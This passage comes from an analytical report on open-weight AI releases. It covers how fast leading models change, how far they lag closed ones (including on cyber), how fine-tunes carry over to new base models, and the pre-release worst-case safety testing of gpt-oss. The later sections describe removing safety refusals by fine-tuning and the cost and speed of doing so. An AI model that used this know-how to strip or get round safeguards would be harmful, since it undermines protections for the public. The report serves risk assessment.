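But counting only new bases would miss some of the releases that most need testing. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro used the same base as V2.5 with far more reinforcement learning, and on 20 October 2026 it was the top open model on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. GLM-5.3 matters even more for safety. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that its hacking abilities emerged during post-training. Z.ai reported that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a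 known software flaw into a working attack. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The two groups ran the test differently, so the exact increase is uncertain, but the models came out only about two months apart.

### How long a model stays the best open one

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. These models held the highest score in turn among those in the table above, starting with R1-0528.

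| Model | Took the lead | Index score | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | 58 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 129 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 70 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | – |

The average lead lasted 65 days. Later changes, inferred from other measurements, came faster. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released on 16 June. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reported that K3 then overtook it. MiMo-V2.6-Pro took the lead next, followed by K3.1 Pro on 4 November. That makes at least three changes in 141 days, an average of at most 47 days per change. Casper's estimate of a new leading model every few weeks is therefore about right for strong releases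 but somewhat too frequent for changes in the lead.

Small differences in the index may be noise. For example, Epoch AI's uncertainty range for K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) largely overlaps with the range for GLM-5.1. Still, the sequence resembles the moving baseline described earlier. Four of the five steps were smaller than 2 points, but together the five raised the best open score by 9.4 points in under eleven months.

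### Why developers release so often

Closed developers are clearly releasing models more often. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the recent history of language models into three eras. The average interval between releases by OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third, which began in late 2025. An open-weight developer that wants to stay within a few months of these companies has to keep releasing models. No comparable record shows an open-weight developer shortening its schedule in response.

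**Reinforcement learning on an old base model** is the best-documented explanation for the updates. Xiaomi described MiMo-V2.6's training in a technical report and showed its progress on a live dashboard. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro on hundreds of types of tasks, and the model scored 61.2% on an internal test of long coding projects, up from 55.95% for K3. Both companies greatly increased the compute they used for reinforcement learning, so such updates can require a lot of it.

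**Learning from other developers** also saves time. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks constant distillation from closed models probably explains much of how open developers keep up. He expects it to matter less as reinforcement learning grows, because models will learn more from their own attempts. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise predicts that restrictions on distillation would not decide the race. Developers learn from open rivals too. NVIDIA, for example, has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train its Nemotron models. Chinese developers also build on methods their competitors publish.

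Attention and money give companies a reason to release early. Interconnects argues that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmark scores than American developers do because appearing to keep up helps them attract investors and users. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 for its coding subscribers on a Saturday, just after Anthropic had angered many researchers, and released the weights three days later. *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026) interprets the launch's odd timing as an attempt to benefit from that anger.

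Moonshot and Z.ai have large sums at stake, though this doesn't prove that money determines when they release models. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million after K2.5, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026), and its last two funding rounds raised a combined total of more than $1.2 billion. Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of $7 billion and was worth about $65 billion by July. Its 2025 revenue was only $105 million, so investors were paying for expected progress.

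A high score doesn't guarantee users. CAISI rated Moonshot's K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but its first-month downloads from Hugging Face were only a tenth of R1's and less than a twentieth of gpt-oss's. Lambert observes that a few successful models get almost all the use. This can push a developer to release another model soon, or to specialise instead.

**State support** is the explanation for the pace of releases with the least evidence behind it. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai, and Lambert notes that several Chinese developers have close ties to the country's scientific institutions. The Beijing Municipal Government publicised K3 two days after its launch. These facts show connections and official approval, but not that a government paid for a particular release or asked for it to come sooner.

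AI is also starting to speed up model development. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that, late in development, an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation, which means rewriting low-level code so that chips run a model faster. The company doesn't say how much time this saved.

### Closed flagships and tighter licences

Some developers of open models keep their strongest models closed. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (September 2025) and Qwen 3.6 Plus (spring 2026) as available only through an API. Meta, whose Llama models were once the leading open models, launched Muse Spark the same way in April 2026. It later released Muse Spark Open, whose licence requires some companies to obtain a separate agreement.

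Licences have become stricter elsewhere too. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Two months later, the licence for GLM-5.3 required companies above a $10 billion threshold to undergo a security review. Moonshot's licence for K2 only required large users to display the model's name. Its licence for K3 also requires hosting companies with revenue above $20 million to negotiate an agreement. Google, by contrast, dropped its usage restrictions with Gemma 4. Lambert points out that courts have not tested many of these terms. The terms may influence a large hosting company, but they do little to stop an anonymous criminal who has downloaded the files.

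The wait between a model's hosted launch and the release of its weights has also grown. Moonshot published K2.6's weights on launch day in April 2026. The wait was 3 days for GLM-5.2 in June, 11 for K3 in July and 12 for K3.1 Pro in October. Z.ai planned to wait two weeks with GLM-5.3, citing safety evaluation and security hardening. The time for review before weights are released can therefore grow even as the field as a whole releases models more often.

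Funding problems may slow some developers down. Interconnects forecast that Chinese open-weight companies would run into funding difficulties as early as late 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later. There is no sign of this yet in K3.1 Pro's release in November.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The usual way to measure the gap between open and closed models is to find when a closed model first reached the open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from Artificial Analysis. On the day their weights came out, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, K3 was 95 days behind, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, an American model released on 1 December 2026, was 175 days behind.

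This lag is smallest on release day and then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. K3.1 Pro's had reached 93 days by 3 December. If a model starts L days behind and leads the open field for T days, its average lag over that time is

L + T/2.

For K3.1 Pro, with L = 64, the average gap would be 94 days if a successor arrived after 60 days and 114 days if it took 100 days. More frequent open releases therefore narrow the average gap even when each new model is equally far behind at launch. Estimates from release days are also smaller than averages over several months.

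Epoch AI calculated such an average for 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. The average gap was four months, or 8 index points. The gap grew to six months if the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's. Epoch AI's earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average of three months.

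Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a similar lag, about 4.4 months, from the length of tasks that models can complete. The data come from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents and measures task length by the time a skilled person would need. The same lag can mean a bigger difference in ability when progress is faster. Mozilla estimates that task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can. If task length doubled every three months, the ratio would be almost 2.8.

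#### Public and private tests

Developers can train on tasks that resemble a published test, which raises scores without an equal gain in general ability. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, so its four-month estimate may be too low. In 2026, open models were roughly four to six months behind closed models across nine public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind across eight private ones. The gap is the time between a closed model first passing a given score on a benchmark and an open model doing so. Some of the extra gap on private benchmarks may come from outside hosting services that run open models with small errors.

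CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 illustrate the difference. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, it scored 75.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Someone who saw only the public result would think the two models were much closer. The tests measure different skills, though, so PortBench being unpublished may not fully explain the wider gap.

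Closed developers sometimes hold back their best models too. Every comparison with publicly available closed models then understates how far ahead those developers are.

#### Cyber abilities

Gaps in hacking ability are more directly relevant to misuse. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute measured these gaps for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The institute also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it.

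The institute therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the results from its simulated networks weaker evidence because it used only a few, and those networks had no active defenders. It also cautioned that open models might not repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Shortly afterwards, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly less capable than the newest closed models.

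GLM-5.3 came closer. At the end of September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that it shared Mythos Preview's strong ability to build complete attacks without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai's own ExploitBench score of 54.4% is consistent with that conclusion, since CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos 5, which scored 78.0%. In October, Barry placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's separate cyber index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

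#### Whether the gap is closing

The UK institute's figures suggest that the gap between open and closed models narrowed in cyber between 2025 and mid-2026. Cloutier and colleagues go further and argue that in each era, open models catch up with the first closed model in half the time they took in the previous era. Catching up took 8.5 months in the second era. In the third, K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, which is close to half that time, but GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which is well over half. Three eras are also a small sample for a trend, and the best closed models had improved by the time open models caught up with the first.

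Other measurements show no narrowing. Epoch AI's general estimate of the gap rose from three months to four, and the gap has grown on both public and private benchmarks since R1 came out in January 2025. In February 2026, Lambert saw a steady gap of about six months and expected six to nine months to remain the norm. The estimates differ partly because the tests measure different things. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but preferred Fable for their daily work.

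## How quickly fine-tuning carries over to a new model

When a stronger open-weight model comes out, people who modified an older one can usually reuse their training examples and test scripts. They can transfer the modification itself only if the two models are closely related, and even then it may work less well. Otherwise they have to train again, which took between 38 minutes and 55 hours per task in recent experiments on small models. There is much less evidence on how long it takes to remove the refusals of the largest models.

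### What has to be done again

Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned a model to summarise patient notes, and a better model appears. The table shows how much of its fine-tuning recipe the hospital could reuse after each kind of update.

| Part of the work | New model is a post-trained update | New model has a new architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Reusable | Reusable, though the new model may divide text differently |
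| Training and hosting software | Usually works as before | Needs new code, which is often ready on release day |
| The trained changes to the weights | May work, often less well | Usually don't fit |
| Evaluation scripts | Reusable | Mostly reusable |
| Evaluation results | Out of date | Out of date |

New software is the hardest item in the table, but only a few specialists have to write it, and for Kimi K3 they wrote it before the model's weights were public.

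Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) note in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* that privacy or storage rules can make the original training data unavailable. The old fine-tuned model can then partly replace the data, as Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *Heirloom* with small models that run on phones. They had fine-tuned models to tag films as 19 different users would. To move a user's preferences to a new model without any stored history, they had the new model write 512 film descriptions and the old one tag them, then trained the new model on those tags. Across three upgrades, the new models' accuracy ended 1.3 to 2.2 points below that of the old ones, compared with 12.1 to 15.4 points below without any personal training. Someone who still has a fine-tuned model can therefore transfer much of what it learned to a new one, even if the data set has been deleted.

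### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method LMSYS used on K3, is a common and cheap way to fine-tune a large model. Let W be one of the model's weight matrices, which is a table of numbers that transforms the signals passing through a layer. LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + BA,

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Training changes only B and A. Their product has the same dimensions as W, so the two can be added. The width of B, which is also the height of A, is the rank r of the adaptation.

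If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains

4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights.

With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain

2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights,

or 0.8% as many. Doubling the rank would double this number. The price of the saving is that BA can combine only 16 independent patterns of change, whereas full fine-tuning can change every weight separately. For many tasks that is enough.

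People call the trained pair of matrices an adapter. Chen and colleagues trained adapters for Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights. Each adapter had 17.4 million weights and took up 35 megabytes. One copy of the base model can serve many users, each with their own adapter, and anyone who already has the base model needs to download only the adapter.

LoRA saves less memory than these figures suggest, because every training example still has to pass through the whole model. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory needed to fine-tune all the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model at about 100 gigabytes. The weights take up 26 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and most of the rest holds the intermediate results and running totals that training requires. LoRA greatly reduces that part but still needs the 26 gigabytes, unless someone compresses the base model first.

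### Adding an old change to a new model

Subtracting a base model from its fine-tuned version gives a list of changes, one for each weight. Someone can try adding the same changes to a newer base:

new fine-tuned model ≈ new base + (old fine-tuned model − old base).

If fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.56, and the weight in the same position of the new base is 0.52, adding the 0.06 difference gives 0.58. The calculation requires no training or data. With LoRA, the difference in each matrix is BA, so loading the old adapter onto the new model has the same effect.

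The method relies on each position having roughly the same function in both models. This is more likely if the models share an origin, for example if the developer made the new base by training the old one further. *Reasoning Vectors* (2025), which transfers reasoning ability between models in this way, lists three requirements: identical architectures, the same way of splitting text into tokens (the pieces a model reads), and a common origin in pre-training.

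#### Between close versions

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested the method on two 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama. They took the difference in weights between the base and post-trained Llama 3.0 models and added it to the Llama 3.1 base model.

| Test | Llama 3.1 base | With the 3.0 difference added | Meta's post-trained Llama 3.1 |
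|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |

The transfer gave the new base model nearly all of an assistant's general behavior. It didn't add the mathematical skill from Meta's newer round of post-training, because the old weight difference didn't contain that skill.

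Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Meta obtained similar results with larger models. In *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, they applied the same sum to Llama models with 70 billion parameters. The combined model averaged 75.9 on the paper's twelve tests, about 95% of the official Llama 3.1's 80.1 but slightly below the 76.2 of the old post-trained Llama 3. The transfer preserved the earlier training but gained nothing overall from the newer base. With 8 billion parameters, the combined model scored about one point higher than the old post-trained model.

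The method is more useful to outsiders for changes that the developer won't make. Cao and colleagues took a medical fine-tune that others had published for Llama 3 and transferred it to Llama 3.1. The result did about as well as the original fine-tune on medical questions and better on general ones. Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.0 in three languages and added the resulting weight changes to the post-trained Llama 3.1. Its score on a test of general knowledge rose from 27.7 to 43.2 in Turkish and from 27.6 to 32.3 in Malagasy. It fell slightly in Sinhala, from 33.0 to 32.3, because Llama 3.1 was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0.

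#### How close is close enough

Lin and colleagues tested how far apart two versions of a model can be for fine-tuning to carry over, using five snapshots from the pre-training of OLMo 2 7B. They fine-tuned each snapshot on the same mathematics examples and added the resulting weight changes to the other snapshots. The final snapshot scored 65.5% on school mathematics before any fine-tuning.

| What they did to the final snapshot | Score |
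|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.5% |
| Added the difference from the snapshot just before it | 77.1% |
| Added the difference from the end of the first training stage | 70.3% |
| Added the difference from the middle of the first stage | 17.3% |
| Fine-tuned it directly | 75.5% |

The difference from the nearest snapshot worked slightly better than direct fine-tuning, while one from a more distant snapshot ruined the model. All five snapshots had the same architecture and came from the same training run, so sharing these isn't enough to ensure that a difference will transfer. Fine-tuning the ruined model easily repaired the damage, though, and brought it to 78.7%, more than the final snapshot reached without the old difference.

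Real updates can fall between these extremes. Alibaba updated Qwen3-4B in 2025 without changing its architecture or vocabulary. The old adapters still loaded, but in Chen and colleagues' film-tagging test they were 7.2 points less accurate on the updated model and did worse for 18 of the 19 users. They still beat an adapter without personal training by about 7 points, so roughly half of the benefit survived. Gu, Fu and colleagues likewise report in *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* that adapters made for earlier versions often perform much worse on later ones.

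#### Between unrelated models

When two developers train separate models, or one developer starts again from random weights, units in the same position can end up with different functions. For example, a layer might have one unit that responds to curved lines and another that responds to straight lines. Swapping the units, together with all their connections, doesn't change the network's output, so separate training runs can end with either order. If P is a matrix that reorders the units between two layers, replacing the weights W₁ and W₂ with PW₁ and W₂Pᵀ leaves the output the same. A real layer has thousands of units, which can be ordered in vastly more ways. Adding the weight changes from fine-tuning one such model to another therefore changes the wrong units.

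Rinaldi and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning carries over between two image-and-text models that had the same architecture but separate pre-training. Adding the first model's fine-tuning changes directly to the second model's weights lowered its accuracy at recognising photographed house numbers from 46.0% to 24.0%, and its accuracy on an unrelated set of images by 16 points. The team then found the order of units that best matched the two models and rearranged the changes to fit before adding them. This raised house-number accuracy from the original 46.0% to 49.6% and barely changed accuracy on the other images. But the first model had scored well above 95% after fine-tuning, so most of the skill it gained did not carry over.

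A new architecture often makes it impossible to add the weight changes from earlier fine-tuning to the new model. When Alibaba moved from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, it cut the 4-billion-parameter model from 36 layers to 32 and replaced three in every four attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, with a different type. It also expanded the vocabulary from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000. Because of these changes, many of the old weights have no counterpart in the new model.

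Some researchers report ways around these obstacles. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) describes transferring adapters between the unrelated Qwen, Llama and Gemma families without training or data, and *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) uses a small amount of information from the new model to select which old changes to keep. *LoRASuite* (2025) matches up layers and attention heads across an upgrade and then fine-tunes briefly. Chen and colleagues tried its mapping on an upgrade of Microsoft's Phi model. The transferred adapter scored 8.9% at film tagging, compared with 26.3% for the new model with no adapter, and brief fine-tuning on 100 examples raised its score to only 26.2%. They had to write their own version because the published code didn't support these models, so the failure may partly reflect their implementation. Still, retraining reached 57.2%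 on the same task, so it is the safer choice for anyone who has the data.

### How long retraining takes

Xu and colleagues measured adaptation time, the time from an update of the base model until an adapter reaches a required quality. They simulated updates by training Llama 3.1 8B further on general instructions, then made new adapters for six text-classification and question-answering tasks on a server with eight graphics cards. Training the adapters from scratch took 12,628 minutes in total, or 8.8 days. Starting from the old adapters cut this to 6,671 minutes. A more elaborate method, which first searches for the best mixture of the old adapter and the changes in the base model, took 5,437 minutes, or 3.8 days. Reusing the old adapters alone therefore achieved more than four fifths of the time saved by the more elaborate method.

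The paper also reports an 8.9-fold speed-up on one task, which is hard to reconcile with these totals. It gives 255,328 seconds (4,255 minutes) for an ordinary run to reach the target, but 2,791 minutes for the complete process on that task.

An old adapter isn't always a good starting point. On the updated Qwen3-4B, Chen and colleagues got results 1 point worse by retraining from the old personal adapter than from a general film-tagging adapter made for the new model. Xu and colleagues could have got a different result because they compared the old adapter with starting from nothing, which is a weaker alternative, and because their simulated updates may have changed the base model less than Alibaba's real one did.

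Measured times vary enormously with the task and equipment.

| Change | Model and equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Film tags for one user, learned from the old model's answers | Qwen3.5-4B on a phone | 38 minutes |
| One text task, with the old adapter reused | Llama 3.1 8B on a server | 4.6 to 22 hours |
| One text task, from nothing | Llama 3.1 8B on a server | 9.5 to 55 hours |
| Competition mathematics, by reinforcement learning | Kimi K3 on data-centre chips | 12 hours |

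The phone finished first mainly because it had much less training data to process. It went through at most 128 film descriptions eight times, or about 1,000 examples counting repeats. One of the server tasks went through 550,152 examples twice, or 1.1 million counting repeats. Changing a model's manner can take very few examples, while teaching it a demanding skill may take many more.

Frequent releases burden large, legitimate services far more than an individual who wants one modified model. If retraining an adapter takes four hours on a single chip, as in Xu and colleagues' illustration, a company with 2,000 adapters needs 8,000 chip-hours after every model update, compared with four for the individual.

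All these times exclude getting the data, software and hardware ready. They also exclude failed attempts, which can easily take longer than the final run.

### Obstacles at the largest scale

Most of these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and K3 has 350 times as many. A LoRA run on K3 trains only a small share of its parameters, but the hardware still has to hold the whole 1.4-terabyte model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, co-written by Z.ai, which publishes such models, concludes that misuse of the largest open models is mainly a risk from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. These models do need substantial hardware, but it can be rented, so the obstacle is mostly money and skill.

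A new architecture causes more delay if the developer publishes the weights without warning, because outside programmers cannot start work on the training software until release day.

Compressed formats can also erase changes made during training. If a format can store only multiples of 0.5 and training changes a weight from 1.0 to 1.1, rounding returns it to 1.0. The weight must change by more than 0.25 to reach the next value. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) reports this problem in a model released in a 4-bit format. In one attempt, the adapter kept growing during training while the rounded model remained identical to the original. The team solved the problem by also training parts of the model stored in a more precise format, and gains appeared after about 60 training steps. Keeping the adapter separate avoids the rounding, but the model then runs somewhat more slowly. LMSYS's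 training run on K3 succeeded despite the model's 4-bit format, so rounding takes some effort to work around but doesn't protect a model from modification.

Loss of quality may be a more lasting obstacle. Fine-tuning a model for one purpose can weaken its other abilities, and a narrow test may not reveal this. Even Chen and colleagues' best transfers, which kept the old average accuracy, mistagged 13% to 15% of the films that the old models had tagged correctly. They made up for most of these errors by correctly tagging films that the old models had got wrong. Anyone who relies on a modified model has to check for such changes, and the check can take longer than the training.

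### Compression, rented training and coding agents

Compression can also make adaptation easier. Chen and colleagues stored most of the base model at 8 bits per weight, which helped them train adapters on phones with 16 gigabytes of memory. Training an adapter for the larger model used a fifth of the battery. Smaller copies of a large open model also take fewer machines to work with.

Hosted fine-tuning services such as Tinker let customers fine-tune models without owning the hardware. The provider handles the technical work for all its customers, so they can start almost as soon as it supports a new model. The provider can also stop misuse, but only if it inspects what customers are training. Toh and Jain cite research in which a team removed a closed model's refusals through the developer's own fine-tuning service.

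Coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, may reduce the time people spend on this work. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests how well agents improve the data used for fine-tuning. An agent prepares a data set, sees how a model trained on it performs, and revises the data. In 61 of 63 runs, the best result was better than the first. The average gains were 8.1 points for using software tools, 6.5 for retrieving information and 4.9 for learning new facts. In its best run on tool use, Kimi K3 raised the score from 68.1 to 82.5 by its sixth evaluation.

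These gains are somewhat overstated, because an agent that tries many versions and keeps the best will sometimes succeed by luck. The benchmark also doesn't test the full process of moving a modification to a new architecture. But the results do suggest that agents can take over much of the trial and error, which the training times above don't include. If so, computation could increasingly be the slowest part of adaptation.

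### How quickly people remove refusals

A Turkish or medical fine-tune can transfer between two Llama versions, so a fine-tune that removes a model's refusals plausibly can too. None of the transfer and retraining experiments above tested this.

The most precise figures for the cost of removing refusals are out of date. They come from studies of Meta's Llama 2, a 2023 model, which Toh and Jain summarise. One team used LoRA to undo the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter chat version for under $200 of computing. Another did the same with the 13-billion version. A third study, on "shadow alignment", needed only about a hundred training examples. The $200 covers computing time but not the researchers' skill, preparation or failed runs. Llama 2 was also much less capable than current models, so people gained far less by removing its refusals.

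K3 has 40 times as many parameters as the largest Llama 2 model. If the cost of fine-tuning rose in proportion, $200 would become $8,000. This estimate is rough because chips and training methods have changed and very large models need more complicated equipment. But even $80,000 would be affordable for a small company or an organised criminal group, so cost alone is unlikely to protect a model of this size.

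Evidence on how soon modified copies appear after a release is less exact. People have removed the refusals of some large open-weight models within days of release, and removing refusals has also worked on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. When K3 came out, it was not publicly known whether this would take longer for the newest and largest models. Some models lose general ability when their refusals are removed, so the date the first such copy appeared is weak evidence of risk unless someone also tests what the copy can still do.

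Casper and colleagues note that harmless fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe when released. The hospital that fine-tunes on patient notes could end up with a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests, even though none of the training examples involved such requests. It would need to repeat its safety tests after each round of fine-tuning and each change of base model.

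Only the first group to remove a model's refusals has to do the work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* observes that this group can pass its copy on to many users. Everyone else needs only the time to download the file or find a host that offers the model. The relevant adaptation time is therefore that of the fastest capable group, and an average over all groups would overstate the protection the delay provides.

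How much a delay helps also depends on how soon a stronger model arrives. If it takes a days to make a working stripped copy, and the best open model changes every T days, such a copy of the current leader exists for a share of the time equal to

1 − a/T, as long as a is less than T.

In the second half of 2026, the leading model changed about every 47 days. A stripped copy of the leading model would be available 94% of the time with a delay of 3 days, but only 36% of the time with a delay of 30 days. Obstacles that delay an attacker by a few days, such as new software or an awkward number format, therefore make little difference. Obstacles that last for weeks would give defenders useful time after each release, although stripped copies of the previous leaders would still be in circulation.

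## What safety testing takes place before weights are published

People have removed the refusals from some large open-weight models within days of release. A developer that wants to know what people could do with its model therefore has to remove the refusals itself and test the result before release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025, and Thinking Machines did it with Inkling, but few other developers report anything similar. Frequent releases limit how much outsiders can test in time, but they are a weaker explanation for why so many developers publish no such tests.

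### What a test of the published version misses

Many safety tests measure how reliably a model refuses. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, introduces an index that combines four public tests with a new one, which checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks. A model scores well if it refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones. The index is useful to a company choosing a model for its customers, but much less useful to a developer deciding whether to publish weights, because an attacker who has the weights can remove the refusals.

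Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of dangerous questions but refuses 95% of all such requests. Someone who asks every question gets useful answers to

0.60 × 0.05 = 3%.

If the developer improves the refusals so that only 1% of requests get through, the figure falls to 0.6% and the model looks five times safer, but the figure is 60% in either case once someone fine-tunes the model to stop refusing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls the difference between the model with its refusals and the model without them the safety gap, and cites evidence that it widens as models get larger.

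Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, reported how often the published version refused unsafe prompts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, describes this as a key flaw because an attacker can train away the refusals or train the model further in a dangerous subject to make it more capable there. Worst-case testing means doing both in the laboratory and measuring the result.

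The result of a safety test depends on which attacker the testers imitate. A student with one rented graphics card will get less out of a model than a professional team with private data. Zhang therefore wants developers to describe the attacker before testing, using six attributes: technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. For open weights, it makes sense to imitate a strong team, because such a team can share its modified model with people who couldn't have made it themselves.

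Even then, a "worst-case" test may not find the worst case. Casper and colleagues point out that the outcome of hostile fine-tuning varies with the data, the number of steps and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Attackers can also delete parts of a model, merge it with another or edit it directly, and testing every combination would be impractical. Testers who find a dangerous ability have strong evidence that it exists, but they may fail to find one only because they missed the right method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that attackers may use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, a harm that a test of the open model alone would miss.

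### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI planned to publish its open model in mid-July 2025. Shortly before launch, chief executive Sam Altman postponed it to allow more safety tests, especially in "high-risk areas", and gave no new date. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes the company's head of research, Aidan Clark, on why the standard was so high: "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI released the weights on 5 August, about three weeks late.

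*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which OpenAI published the same day, describes a hypothetical attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialised data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. OpenAI's researchers took the attacker's role and used the company's own reinforcement-learning software to train a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models.

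Researchers removed the model's refusals by rewarding it whenever it complied with an unsafe request. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model scored about as well as before on general tests such as the GPQA science questions.

#### Biology

The researchers then trained the model to answer biology questions with a web browser, because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing helps considerably. The training material included public and private question sets, as well as laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted mistakes for gpt-oss to find. The researchers added the protocols because, in early runs, the model trailed human experts most at spotting such mistakes.

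Four internal tests measured the result. The scores of human experts come from the study and from *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Task | Human score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Explain steps in creating a biological threat | About 20% (experts) | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about things specialists rarely write down | 63% (80th-percentile expert) | Above |
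| ProtocolQA | Find and fix errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median expert) | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |

The published version of gpt-oss scored 0% on the long-form questions because it refused to answer. A developer that tested only that version would have recorded a perfect safety result for a model that could outscore experts after fine-tuning. The model did have a real limit in troubleshooting laboratory work, where extra training on protocols did not bring it up to the experts' level.

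OpenAI calls a model's biological capability "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It had judged o3 to be below that level, so it compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3 on every internal biology test except tacit knowledge, where it scored one point higher. (In the model card, which used the release version of gpt-oss, o3 scored higher on that test as well.) SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests and found that the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average.

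A result below o3 gives only limited reassurance. METR (2025), in its review of the study's method, describes o3 as close to the High level, and by then OpenAI was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High for biology. The tests are also an indirect measure, because they assess how well a model answers questions, while OpenAI's definition of High concerns what a novice could do with the model's help.

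#### Cyber

For hacking, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to recover hidden text. They gave it a browser and a terminal with standard hacking tools, and blocked websites that contained solutions.

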